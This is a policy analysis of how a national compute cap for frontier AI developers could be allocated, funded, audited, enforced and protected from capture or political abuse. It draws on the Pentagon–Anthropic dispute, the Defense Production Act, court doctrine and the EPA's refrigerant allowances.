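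### Paying for evaluators and sharing the work

A size threshold exempts smaller developers from evaluation, while public money can cover the cost and keep the requirement. Anthropic suggests that the government fund evaluators, or that the industry pay into a common pool, with highly rated evaluators assigned to developers at random in the most serious cases. Suppose three fictional developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have 50, 30 and 20 units of compute and each need a $10 million evaluation. If they split the total in proportion to compute, Alder pays $15 million, Birch $9 million and Cedar $6 million, instead of $10 million each. A pool also makes it harder for a developer to buy a favorable report. CNA reports that Anthropic's later draft bill would still let developers pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators paid this way could still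 favor a developer in the hope of being hired again.

Money alone will not produce evaluators quickly. An earlier version of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If a cap began while evaluators were scarce, the largest developers could book most of them, and a small developer might lose compute because nobody was free to inspect it. The allocator should let a developer keep its share while it waits for an inspection it requested on time.

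Sharing also cuts costs. A developer could use one audit to satisfy the allocator, Illinois and the EU, if each agreed to accept it. Evaluators could examine closely related versions of a model together, since such versions often behave alike. Small developers could rent space in a data center that has already passed a security inspection. If ten of them split a $30 million security bill equally, each would pay $3 million. Each would still have to control which of its staff could access its model weights, and a thief who broke into the shared site might steal all ten companies' models.

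### A reserved share for entrants

None of these measures helps an entrant whose share is too small to train on. An allocator could reserve part of the allowance for newcomers, but a modest reserve would support few large training runs. If the allowance were 5 million H100s, a 5% reserve would be 250,000 chips, enough each year for about four final training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. If ten entrants split the reserve equally, each would need two and a half years for one run, more than half of the chips' four-year working life.

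Giving the whole reserve to one or two entrants at a time would be more useful. But the allocator would then have to choose among applicants, and comparing their plans could cause the same problems as the FCC's hearings. A lottery among applicants that had passed the security inspection would be simpler. The FCC's cellular lotteries attracted speculators because winners could sell their licenses, so entrants would have to be barred from reselling their shares.

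A public computing cluster is another possibility. SB 53 provides for one called CalCompute, which might be housed within the University of California. According to the legislature's fiscal analysis, any cost to the university is unknown but potentially significant. Researchers could use such a cluster instead of each running a secure data center, but the cluster would need a share of the national allowance.

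### What small developers could do unwatched

Every exemption for small developers assumes that they are not dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of compute thresholds gives a reason to doubt this. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Running many small models together, or letting a single model reason for longer, can also improve performance. A spending threshold would likewise miss a small company that did this.

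As CNAS (2024) argued, limits on compute would slow the spread of AI capabilities but not stop it, because algorithms keep improving. Anthropic concedes that a law might eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

New York's legislators tried to cover distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and transfers much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. An earlier text of the RAISE Act included models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Appenzeller and Perault's DeepSeek example would have fallen outside even that clause if regulators had counted only its final run, which cost under $1,000.

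A company with no revenue and $900 million a year in research spending would also be exempt, because it falls below both of Anthropic's financial thresholds. If it spent half of that money on compute, at $75 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, it could buy 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Much of that would go to experiments, but the company could still train a model well above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which California calls a model "frontier".

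An allocator could avoid most of this by separating the duties by cost. Reporting incidents on time, keeping logs and giving evaluators access are fairly cheap, so every developer with a share could do them. Stronger security could be required only when a model reaches certain capabilities, the same kind of trigger that already suits evaluation results. A small developer whose model crossed such a trigger would need the same protection as a large one, because stealing either model would be equally useful to a thief.

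The government could pay for small developers' security instead of exempting them from the requirement. If five small developers each needed $30 million a year, the bill would be $150 million. In a country whose developers spend $50 billion a year on compute, a 0.3% levy on that spending would cover it. A company with a $10 billion budget would spend the same percentage of its budget on the same security.

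## Could the allocator favor established firms or punish disfavored ones?

An allocator could become unfair in two ways. AI companies might persuade it to set easy conditions or keep newcomers out, which is known as regulatory capture. Or the government might use it to reward friendly companies and punish critics. Keeping officials at a distance from the companies helps prevent capture, but it does not stop a president from using the allocator against a company he or she dislikes.

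### How companies capture a regulator

In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. They tend to get it because a few companies share the gains while millions of people share the costs. Suppose a lenient rule is worth $500 million a year to five AI developers and costs the American public the same amount. Each developer gains $100 million and will gladly pay for lobbyists, while each American loses about $1.50 and will probably never hear of the rule.

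Capture theory has trouble explaining why Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, against the wishes of most established companies in both industries. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. To establish capture, they would want evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry's own efforts caused the shift.

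The evidence is stronger where researchers can compare many individual decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied American patent examiners, some of whom later join law firms that represent inventors. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and to other firms that might have hired them. An official who scores AI developers and could earn far more working for one would be in a similar position.

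The evidence on AI policy is mainly expert opinion. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists, who worried mostly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting (shaping which problems policymakers discuss) as a way companies influence policy, and 13 named direct advocacy. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) warns that licensing could protect established companies from competition, and that governments lack the technical staff to run it well.

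A cap would partly set the established companies against each other. Every unit that Alder, the largest of the three hypothetical developers, gains must come from Birch or Cedar, so each would challenge the others' claims, and the allocator would hear both sides. But all three would want mild conditions and no units reserved for newcomers. If the allocator set aside 5 of 100 units for entrants, each would lose 5% of its share. Few entrants could object, because most would not exist yet.

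### Who wrote the 2026 proposals?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks for a federal law within eight days of each other, and by October Anthropic was showing congressional offices a draft bill. According to Semafor, AI companies, along with advocacy groups, were also commenting on the Senate's draft before the public could read it.

Companies can also influence rules more subtly than by drafting them, for instance by shaping how safety is defined. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint defines safety as preventing catastrophes and leaves out fraud, discrimination and job losses. She considers this defensible, because the worst harms are catastrophic, but also convenient, because everyday harms drive most AI regulation and its continuing costs to companies. Wei's experts worried about this kind of agenda-setting.

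The blueprint would also have CAISI, the government's evaluation body, develop its test methods with the companies it will test. Khan accepts that the government now lacks the model access, methods and staff to do this alone, though it could acquire all three. She warns that when an agency keeps updating its standards, it is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. She recommends ordinary administrative procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed change, takes public comments and gives reasons for its decision. An allocator would need this too, because the people best able to advise it on whether a condition was practical would work for the developers whose compute depended on the answer.

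An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that evaluators may understate problems if developers choose and pay them, as Anthropic's draft would allow. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

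The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors wrongly reported a reading as legal about 80% less often, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to know which mattered most. Rechecking would also prove less in AI, where a second evaluator can honestly disagree with the first.

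The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether licensed evaluators remained independent. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

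### Does a developer's support discredit a rule?

A company may back a rule because it already does what the rule requires, because the rule hurts its rivals more, or because it thinks the rule is right. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which binds Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of these motives mattered most. Looking at what a proposal's clauses would do is more useful than trying to infer its backers' motives.

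Critics of Anthropic's draft disagree about its faults. Sacks thinks it would burden small developers, while safety advocates think it would be too easy on large ones. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a court would decide whether to block a model "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode observes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

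These objections count against the suspicion that AI companies propose strict rules to shut out competitors. They fit the fear of Wei's experts that industry influence weakens rules. But Hashim considers the draft's security provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, so the draft is not weak throughout.

Legislators' authorship is also a poor guide to a bill's quality. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override too many state laws.

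Distrust of the executive branch may also explain the weak shutdown clause in Anthropic's draft. Hashim describes the bill as the work of a company trying to protect itself after a "capricious" executive branch targeted it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock wrote that even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken the emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch. Those are the powers, he argued, that a president hostile to one company could most easily abuse. Cimino said that the power to halt a model should be "guarded against abuse". Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards.

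### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists these facts as undisputed.

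On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The government usually reserves this penalty for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The formal designation followed in early March under two separate laws.

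Trump accused Anthropic of trying to dictate how the military fights and of putting troops in danger. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. A Pentagon memo said the department could not trust Anthropic, citing its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. In its February 27 reply, the company called the designation "legally unsound" and a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government.

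Two courts considered largely the same facts and reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An adversary | Any person, even without bad intent |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
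| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Harmful error | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Huamani (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, which it wrote after taking two of the three measures against the company. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed declaring it essential to national security. Immediately afterwards, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and told the company "we are very close here". The government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it.

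The appeals court found no connection between the exclusion and Anthropic's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied partly on an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. Judge Lin had described what appears to be the same occasion as a problem with an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic quickly helped to fix. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

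The strongest sign of retaliation is how far the original measures reached. A department that distrusts a supplier's software can stop buying it, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. But the department does not need to stop a contractor from using the same software for civilian work.

### The June suspension

The evidence that the government retaliated in June is much weaker. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports Anthropic's account that export controls on its two strongest models forced it to halt access on June 12, and that it restored access on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls. The government had a plausible security reason for them, because Anthropic's Mythos model had proved very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Judge Lin's ruling covered only the February and March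 measures.

Whatever the motive, officials stopped a leading developer's best models for 19 days without a new law. Mowshowitz argues that a formal power, which a developer could quickly challenge in court, would be better than improvised ones.

### What a hostile government could do with compute

A supply chain designation can lose a developer some of its customers, but losing its compute share could stop all its work. The threat alone might be enough to make a developer comply with an official's demand. If the invented developer that would lose $477 million from a 10% cut thought refusing a demand carried a 20% chance of that cut, it would make financial sense to accept any demand that cost it less than about $95 million. The developer might drop a restriction on military use or stop criticizing the government, and no court would ever hear of the threat.

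Rivals would also have less reason to help a disfavored firm. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Under a national cap, their employers could receive any compute allowance that Anthropic lost.

The risk that an allocator would favor or punish particular firms strengthens the AI Futures Project's case for uniform compute limits, which are harder to turn against one company than judgments of risk. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a violation, but investigators could catch this more easily because the rule defines exactly what the company may do.

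A uniform rule can still single out a company. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services, and he told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised the same concerns. A government could likewise require every developer with a compute share to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, and only the developers that refused would lose compute.

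The law creating the cap should therefore list the safety conditions and forbid the allocator from adding unrelated ones. It should also define the conditions narrowly, since the Pentagon lost under the law with the narrower definition of risk and won under the one with the broader definition. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the broader reading could let the government use the law against American suppliers whose usage limits conflict with its needs. The allocator should be separate from any department that buys AI, so that a contract dispute cannot affect a developer's share of compute.

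### Published formulas and several assessors

If the allocator publishes its formula and each developer's results, anyone can recalculate the shares and spot an unexplained cut. The law could also prevent a cut from taking effect until the allocator publishes its reasons. A similar rule would have stopped the Pentagon from acting in February before it wrote down its reasons.

If the allocator published everything, a low security score would show thieves which developer to attack. It could instead show the scores in confidence to the other developers' auditors. A published formula would also give companies something precise to lobby over, as European industry lobbied over its emission benchmarks.

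Using several assessors limits the damage one can do, but averaging their scores, as the AI Futures Project proposes, still gives a single biased assessor a lot of influence. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and four of five assessors give Alder 72, while the fifth, under pressure from an official, gives it 57. The average is 69, and Alder fails. The median, or middle score, is still 72, and it would also be 72 if the fifth assessor favored Alder and scored it too high.

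The median is slightly less accurate than the average when every assessor is honest. If each assessor's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, Alder would wrongly fail about 23% of the time with the median and 19% with the average. That seems an acceptable loss of accuracy in exchange for protection against bias. Neither method helps if one official appoints all five assessors, or if Alder gives them all the same misleading data.

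### Cooling-off periods, contact records and expiry dates

The patent study supports a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for the developers they oversaw. But this rule could deter people the government needs, since many who understand frontier models work for those developers and may want to go back. Paying officials during the wait would make the rule easier to accept. If 50 people left each year on salaries of $300,000, paying them all for a year would cost $15 million, or 0.03% of developers' compute spending if that were $50 billion a year.

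Cooling-off periods don't protect an official from the president, but contact records can help with both dangers. In many proceedings, the FCC requires people who lobby it privately to file a summary of what they said, which makes it harder to hide private lunches like those in the Boston television case. A compute law should apply the same rule to calls from the White House and members of Congress.

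Records also help a company prove why officials acted. Judge Lin could compare the Pentagon's stated reasons with three months of emails between the department and Anthropic, and with the president's posts. If a president telephoned the allocator instead, there would be no such evidence unless the law required officials to record the call.

Expiry dates work better for penalties than for the whole scheme. Trump's order of February 27 had no end date. A cut to a developer's compute could instead lapse after 90 days unless the allocator made a new finding, as the FRONTIER Act requires for its emergency orders. If the whole scheme expired every five years, Congress would have to review it, and developers would lobby over each renewal. If Congress missed a renewal while a treaty still limited the country's compute, nobody would have the authority to divide the allowance.

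### Private certifiers instead of one regulator

Some of these problems come from giving one public body so much power. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central regulator is a poor choice for practical and political reasons. He proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, and the certifiers would compete on cost, methods and technical standards.

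If certifiers competed, a developer that one treated unfairly could go to another. Careless developers could also look for the most lenient certifier, which is Bullock's objection to the unlicensed evaluators in Anthropic's draft. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but developers would push much harder for leniency if compute were at stake.

A cap would also make participation compulsory. A developer that distrusts the certifiers in Ball's proposal can stay out and carry on without the legal protection, but a developer without a share of a capped allowance cannot train a frontier model at all. Some public body must still keep track of the national total.

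Private certifiers could check whether developers met the safety conditions, and the allocator could then auction compute to those that passed. Officials would no longer decide how much compute each developer received, although richer companies could buy more. The government could still pressure a disfavored developer by withdrawing authorization from any certifier that approved it, so the law would have to limit the reasons for removing a certifier.

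## Who could lawfully allocate compute, and how would it check and withdraw shares?

Congress would have to write safeguards against favoritism into a statute, but a president in a hurry might try to rely on existing law. Two American laws give the executive branch some control over chips. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for the national defense, and export-control law lets the Commerce Department decide which technology may go abroad. Either could support part of a conditional allocation for a time, but a lasting scheme would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

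### Stretching the Defense Production Act

Title I of the DPA lets the President put government orders ahead of others, which federal agencies do routinely. It also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" and do so "upon such conditions" as seem necessary for the national defense. Chips are materials, data centers are facilities, and cloud computing is arguably a service. A compute share would look much like an "allotment", which Commerce Department rules under the Act already describe as an order capping how much of a material, service or facility may go to a particular use.

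Hardly anyone has tested this power in court. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and has barely used it since. He thinks the broad wording arguably favors the government, but that a demand is harder to defend the further it strays from priority access to existing products. A condition that chip owners keep their hardware secure would therefore be easier to defend than one that they publish safety research.

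Recent plans and orders have aimed to increase someone's access to a resource. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that the government could use the Act to obtain chips for a public cloud. In March 2026 the Energy Department told an oil company, Sable, to "prioritize and allocate" space in a pipeline. According to the Roosevelt Institute (2026), the pipeline was carrying oil within days for the first time in over a decade, and California sued. A cap would do the opposite by stopping companies from using chips they own, even if nobody else needs them.

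The findings the Act requires fit a compute cap badly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the country cannot meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips may well be scarce, but the disruption test suits a government that needs the chips itself much better than one that wants fewer of them running.

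The penalties are also an awkward fit. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, although the prison term would worry its executives.

The Act is also close to expiring. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the end date for most of the Act's powers from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records that the President signed the stopgap law on September 2. A House bill, approved 41–0 in committee, would extend the powers to 2031 but would let the President use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Developers deciding whether to buy four-year chips would put little trust in shares that rested on a ten-week extension.

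### Export controls

Export-control law covers chips and software that leave the country, and some activities of Americans abroad. In June it allowed the government to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models. But it does not let the Commerce Department tell an American company how many of its own chips it may run in the United States.

The closest thing to a chip quota that depends on security is the Commerce Department's abandoned January 2025 rule. Most countries outside a group of close allies would each have had a national limit of about 50,000 advanced chips. A company based in one of those countries could have received up to 320,000 over two years if it met strict security standards. Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, so it shows that officials can write such a quota but not that the quota would work.

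Commerce might try to make a developer's licenses for foreign data centers depend on its safety practices at home. That would put pressure only on developers that build abroad.

### What the courts would require

In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, during the Korean War, for which Congress had passed the Defense Production Act (DPA). A president who announced a compute cap today would face the same question about authority, and the Court has since made it harder to rely on an old or vague statute.

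Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected limits on power-plant emissions that owners could have met by shifting to cleaner plants or trading allowances, because Congress had not clearly authorized such a scheme. Rozenshtein notes that the Court recently used the doctrine against President Trump's emergency tariffs. The DPA does openly authorize the government to direct economic activity, so a short allocation to meet a military need might survive. A permanent ceiling on the AI industry's compute, meant to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, looks much more like the scheme the Court rejected in *West Virginia*.

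Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear law means, even a new one, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading as they used to. If Congress required "adequate security" and the allocator took this to mean RAND's level 4, a judge who thought level 3 adequate could overrule it. If Congress instead told the allocator to choose the level each year, the judge would ask only whether it had stayed within its powers and explained its choice.

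That explanation has to connect the decision to evidence. This test is called **reasoned decision-making**, and the FCC failed it in *Bechtel*. An allocator that cut shares by 10% would have to show why it didn't choose 5% or 20%. Congress could avoid much of this argument by writing the percentage into the law, as the EU did with its emission allowances.

**Due process** requires the government to give a company notice and a fair chance to respond before taking away something it is entitled to keep. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need for speed. The Administrative Procedure Act adds two rules for licenses, and a compute share would probably count as one:

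- Before an agency suspends or revokes a license, it must warn the holder in writing and allow time to comply, unless the violation was willful or public safety requires faster action.
- If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old license stays in force until the agency decides.

Under the renewal rule, an allocator that missed its January deadline could not reduce anyone's share until it caught up. Congress exempted DPA decisions from both rules, but not from court review. The exemptions make the DPA easier for officials to use, but they also leave a company that officials dislike with less protection.

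**Property claims** depend on what the government takes. Congress can state that a share is a temporary permission and not property, as it did for the refrigerant allowances described below. The chips do belong to the developer, so the government would have to pay if it seized them. It may not have to pay if it only orders the developer to leave them idle. In 1942 the government shut gold mines to free miners and equipment for war work, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation. A peacetime cap would be a harder case, but an allocator would face less legal risk if it left the hardware where it was.

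Withdrawing a share has one legal advantage over a fine, because agencies have long withdrawn permissions without a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties against them.

### What the European Union could do now

The EU has no power to divide compute either. The AI Act gives the European Commission power over dangerous models but not over how many chips a developer runs. The EU's 2023 Chips Act lets the Commission order certain chip factories to fill priority orders in a shortage, which is closer to the DPA's power to put some orders ahead of others than to its allocation power.

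In an emergency, EU member states could act quickly under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In summer 2022 they used it to agree on a voluntary 15% cut in gas use, with an option to make it compulsory, and let each country decide how to meet the target. A lasting compute cap would need ordinary legislation, like the law behind the carbon market. National security is each country's responsibility, so the cap would probably exclude military compute.

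The EU has a head start on counting compute because data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 H100s, must already report their energy use every year.

### Reports, auditors and meters

An allocator with a legal mandate would first need to know who has the chips. Data-center operators would report how many chips they run, where, at what utilization and for which customers. This step has some legal precedent, because the Biden administration used the DPA's information-gathering powers, not Title I, to make developers report large training runs. Operators already keep most of these records, so a government could start collecting them within months.

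Electricity use provides a rough check on the reports. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts. An operator that hid another 10,000 would draw 14 megawatts more, as much as over 10,000 American homes. But the operator could blame inefficient cooling, and the comparison would miss a secret site that reports nothing. For registered chips, regulators can also check location by timing replies. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of a query is at most 1,000 kilometers away.

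O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that an owner could get around this check by extracting a chip's secret key and loading it onto another chip, which would then answer from the approved site. Slow answers are less of a problem because the allocator can treat a chip that fails to prove its location as missing.

Embedded auditors would learn things that counting chips and measuring power use cannot reveal. They could watch whether staff loosened security after an inspection, ask engineers what an unexplained job was for, and compare a sample of logs with the company's reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and moves them on after several years so that they don't grow too close to the operators. Placing ten auditors at each of five frontier developers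 would take only 50 people, although people with the right skills are scarce.

Auditors inside a company would still miss what the company had missed. When OpenAI found its Medicare breach, it was searching records of billions of agent runs, far more than 50 people could read. No American law gives auditors a right to work inside an AI company, but Congress could make access a condition of holding a share. Courts have generally let the government make inspection a condition of a permit when the inspection serves the permit's purpose.

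The most ambitious check is a chip that stops without a renewed license. O'Gara and colleagues describe a meter that counts the chip's work and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licensed amount runs out. The allocator signs each license with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. A number that rises with each license keeps the owner from using one twice, and the chip's identity number keeps the owner from copying a license to another chip.

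Clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations, may be the best thing to meter because they are easy to count and hard to falsify. But they measure a developer's use imperfectly, because a chip keeps ticking while it waits for data. Newer chips also do more in each tick, so the allocator would need a conversion rate for each chip model.

The length of the license determines how fast a cut takes effect. After the allocator decided to stop a chip, the chip would keep running for three or four days on average with weekly licenses, and for about six weeks with quarterly ones. If the country had 5 million chips, the allocator would issue 260 million weekly licenses a year, or about eight a second, which computers can do easily. But with weekly licenses, if the licensing system failed for more than a week, every AI data center in the country would stop.

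Experts disagree about how ready the technology for licensing AI chips is. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version. Intel sells licenses that unlock features of its processors, and many computers will not start with unauthorized software. O'Gara and colleagues call research on licensing AI chips nascent and ask whether such start-up checks would resist tampering. Both views are plausible, because how secure the checks must be depends on who might tamper with them. An American developer would want to avoid being caught, whereas a foreign government might not care.

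If the meter could not be added to existing chips and developers replaced a quarter of their stock each year, only half the chips would have one after two years. In the meantime, the allocator would have to rely on reports and visits.

These devices count compute use and enforce a limit, but they don't show whether a developer is careful. Evidence on whether developers meet the safety conditions comes from evaluators and inspectors. Counting use requires far less intrusion than some plans assume. Aguirre would limit oversight to usage data, with no access to models or their contents, and would let outsiders inspect the software that collects the data.

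### The refrigerant allowances

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already runs a national cap and can take away companies' shares of it for misconduct. In 2020 Congress ordered an 85% cut by 2036 in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that strongly warm the climate. Each year the EPA gives companies allowances to produce or import HFCs, mainly based on their past activity. From 2024 to 2028 the annual total is 60% of its original level.

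A company that submits false data, imports without enough allowances or hides its ties to another applicant can lose allowances in different ways:

- The EPA can **withhold** them until the company puts the problem right.
- It can **revoke** them and give them to other companies.
- It can **retire** them, so that they expire and nobody uses them.
- It can **ban** the company from receiving or trading allowances.

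The EPA gives 30 days' notice and states its reasons, and the company has 14 days to object. When a company has exceeded its allowances, it has generally taken back 1.5 times the excess.

A compute allocator could use the same powers to hold, move or retire a careless developer's units. If it applied the EPA's penalty for excess use, Alder, the largest of the three invented developers, would lose 6 units the next year for using 4 too many.

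In 2023 the D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's plan to track refrigerant cylinders with QR codes because Congress had not given the agency that power. A compute law should therefore authorize chip registries, meters and resident auditors by name. In *IGas Holdings v. EPA* (2025), the same court rejected an argument that Congress had given the agency too much freedom in dividing refrigerant allowances.

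The comparison is weaker on enforcement against large companies. The EPA deals with dozens of firms and can refuse a small importer without attracting much attention. A compute allocator would deal with about five developers, some of them government suppliers.

### From a warning to revocation

A compute law could set out its penalties in advance. The table applies one possible version to Alder.

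| Step | Reason | Effect on Alder's 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Incomplete logs | None for 30 days, while Alder fixes them |
| Withholding | The logs are still incomplete | 5 units on hold until an auditor approves the repair |
| Partial revocation | No repair after six months | Alder loses the 5 units for the rest of the year |
| Suspension | An immediate danger, such as a theft in progress | Training stops for up to 45 days |
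| Revocation | Deliberate or repeated concealment | Alder loses everything, after a hearing |

Suspension may take less compute from a developer than a partial cut, though it sounds harsher. If Alder uses 15 of its units for research and 35 for customers, stopping all research for 45 days takes away under 2 units of compute. A cut of 5 units for a year takes away more than twice as much. Suspension hurts mainly by interrupting a training run, so it suits emergencies better than punishment.

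An appeal is useful only if it is fast. Rozenshtein, discussing a possible DPA order against Anthropic, expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days. A developer would have a good argument for one, since lost training time is hard to value in money and the government rarely pays damages for regulatory mistakes. But judges may hesitate when the government claims an immediate danger.

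For ordinary cuts, the law could require an independent panel to decide within 30 days and let Alder keep the disputed units until then. If the allocator made an emergency cut before the panel decided and the cut turned out to be wrong, it could replace the lost compute from a reserve, with a little extra for the delay.

### The idle chips and the stranded customers

Revoking a share does not move any hardware. If the allocator transfers 5 units from Alder to Birch, Birch may have no spare chips to use them on, while Alder's chips stand idle. Birch could solve this by leasing Alder's chips, unless Alder was penalized for poor security, because Birch would then be putting its model weights in an unsafe building.

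To protect customers, an allocator could require that a cut come out of research first. If Alder lost 10 units, its customers would keep all 35 of theirs, and its research would fall from 15 units to 5. If its newest model were the problem, Alder could serve customers with an older one.

Full revocation is much harder. Suppose Birch and Cedar, with 50 units between them, also use 70% for customers. Even if both stopped all research, they would have only 15 units for Alder's customers, who need 35, so someone would have to keep Alder's data centers running. Bank regulators handle a similar problem by finding a buyer in advance, often closing a failed bank on a Friday and reopening it under the new owner on Monday. Each large developer could file a plan for running its service under outside management. The law should also protect cloud companies from lawsuits if obeying the allocator forces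 them to break a contract, as the DPA does for companies that follow its orders.

### Would an allocator dare?

The government's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government's dependence on a developer can make it harder to act against that developer. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon's steps against the company threatened to undermine the Pentagon's own adoption of AI. The Pentagon went ahead anyway, so a government will sometimes cut off a supplier it relies on. But the dispute was over a contract, not safety, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

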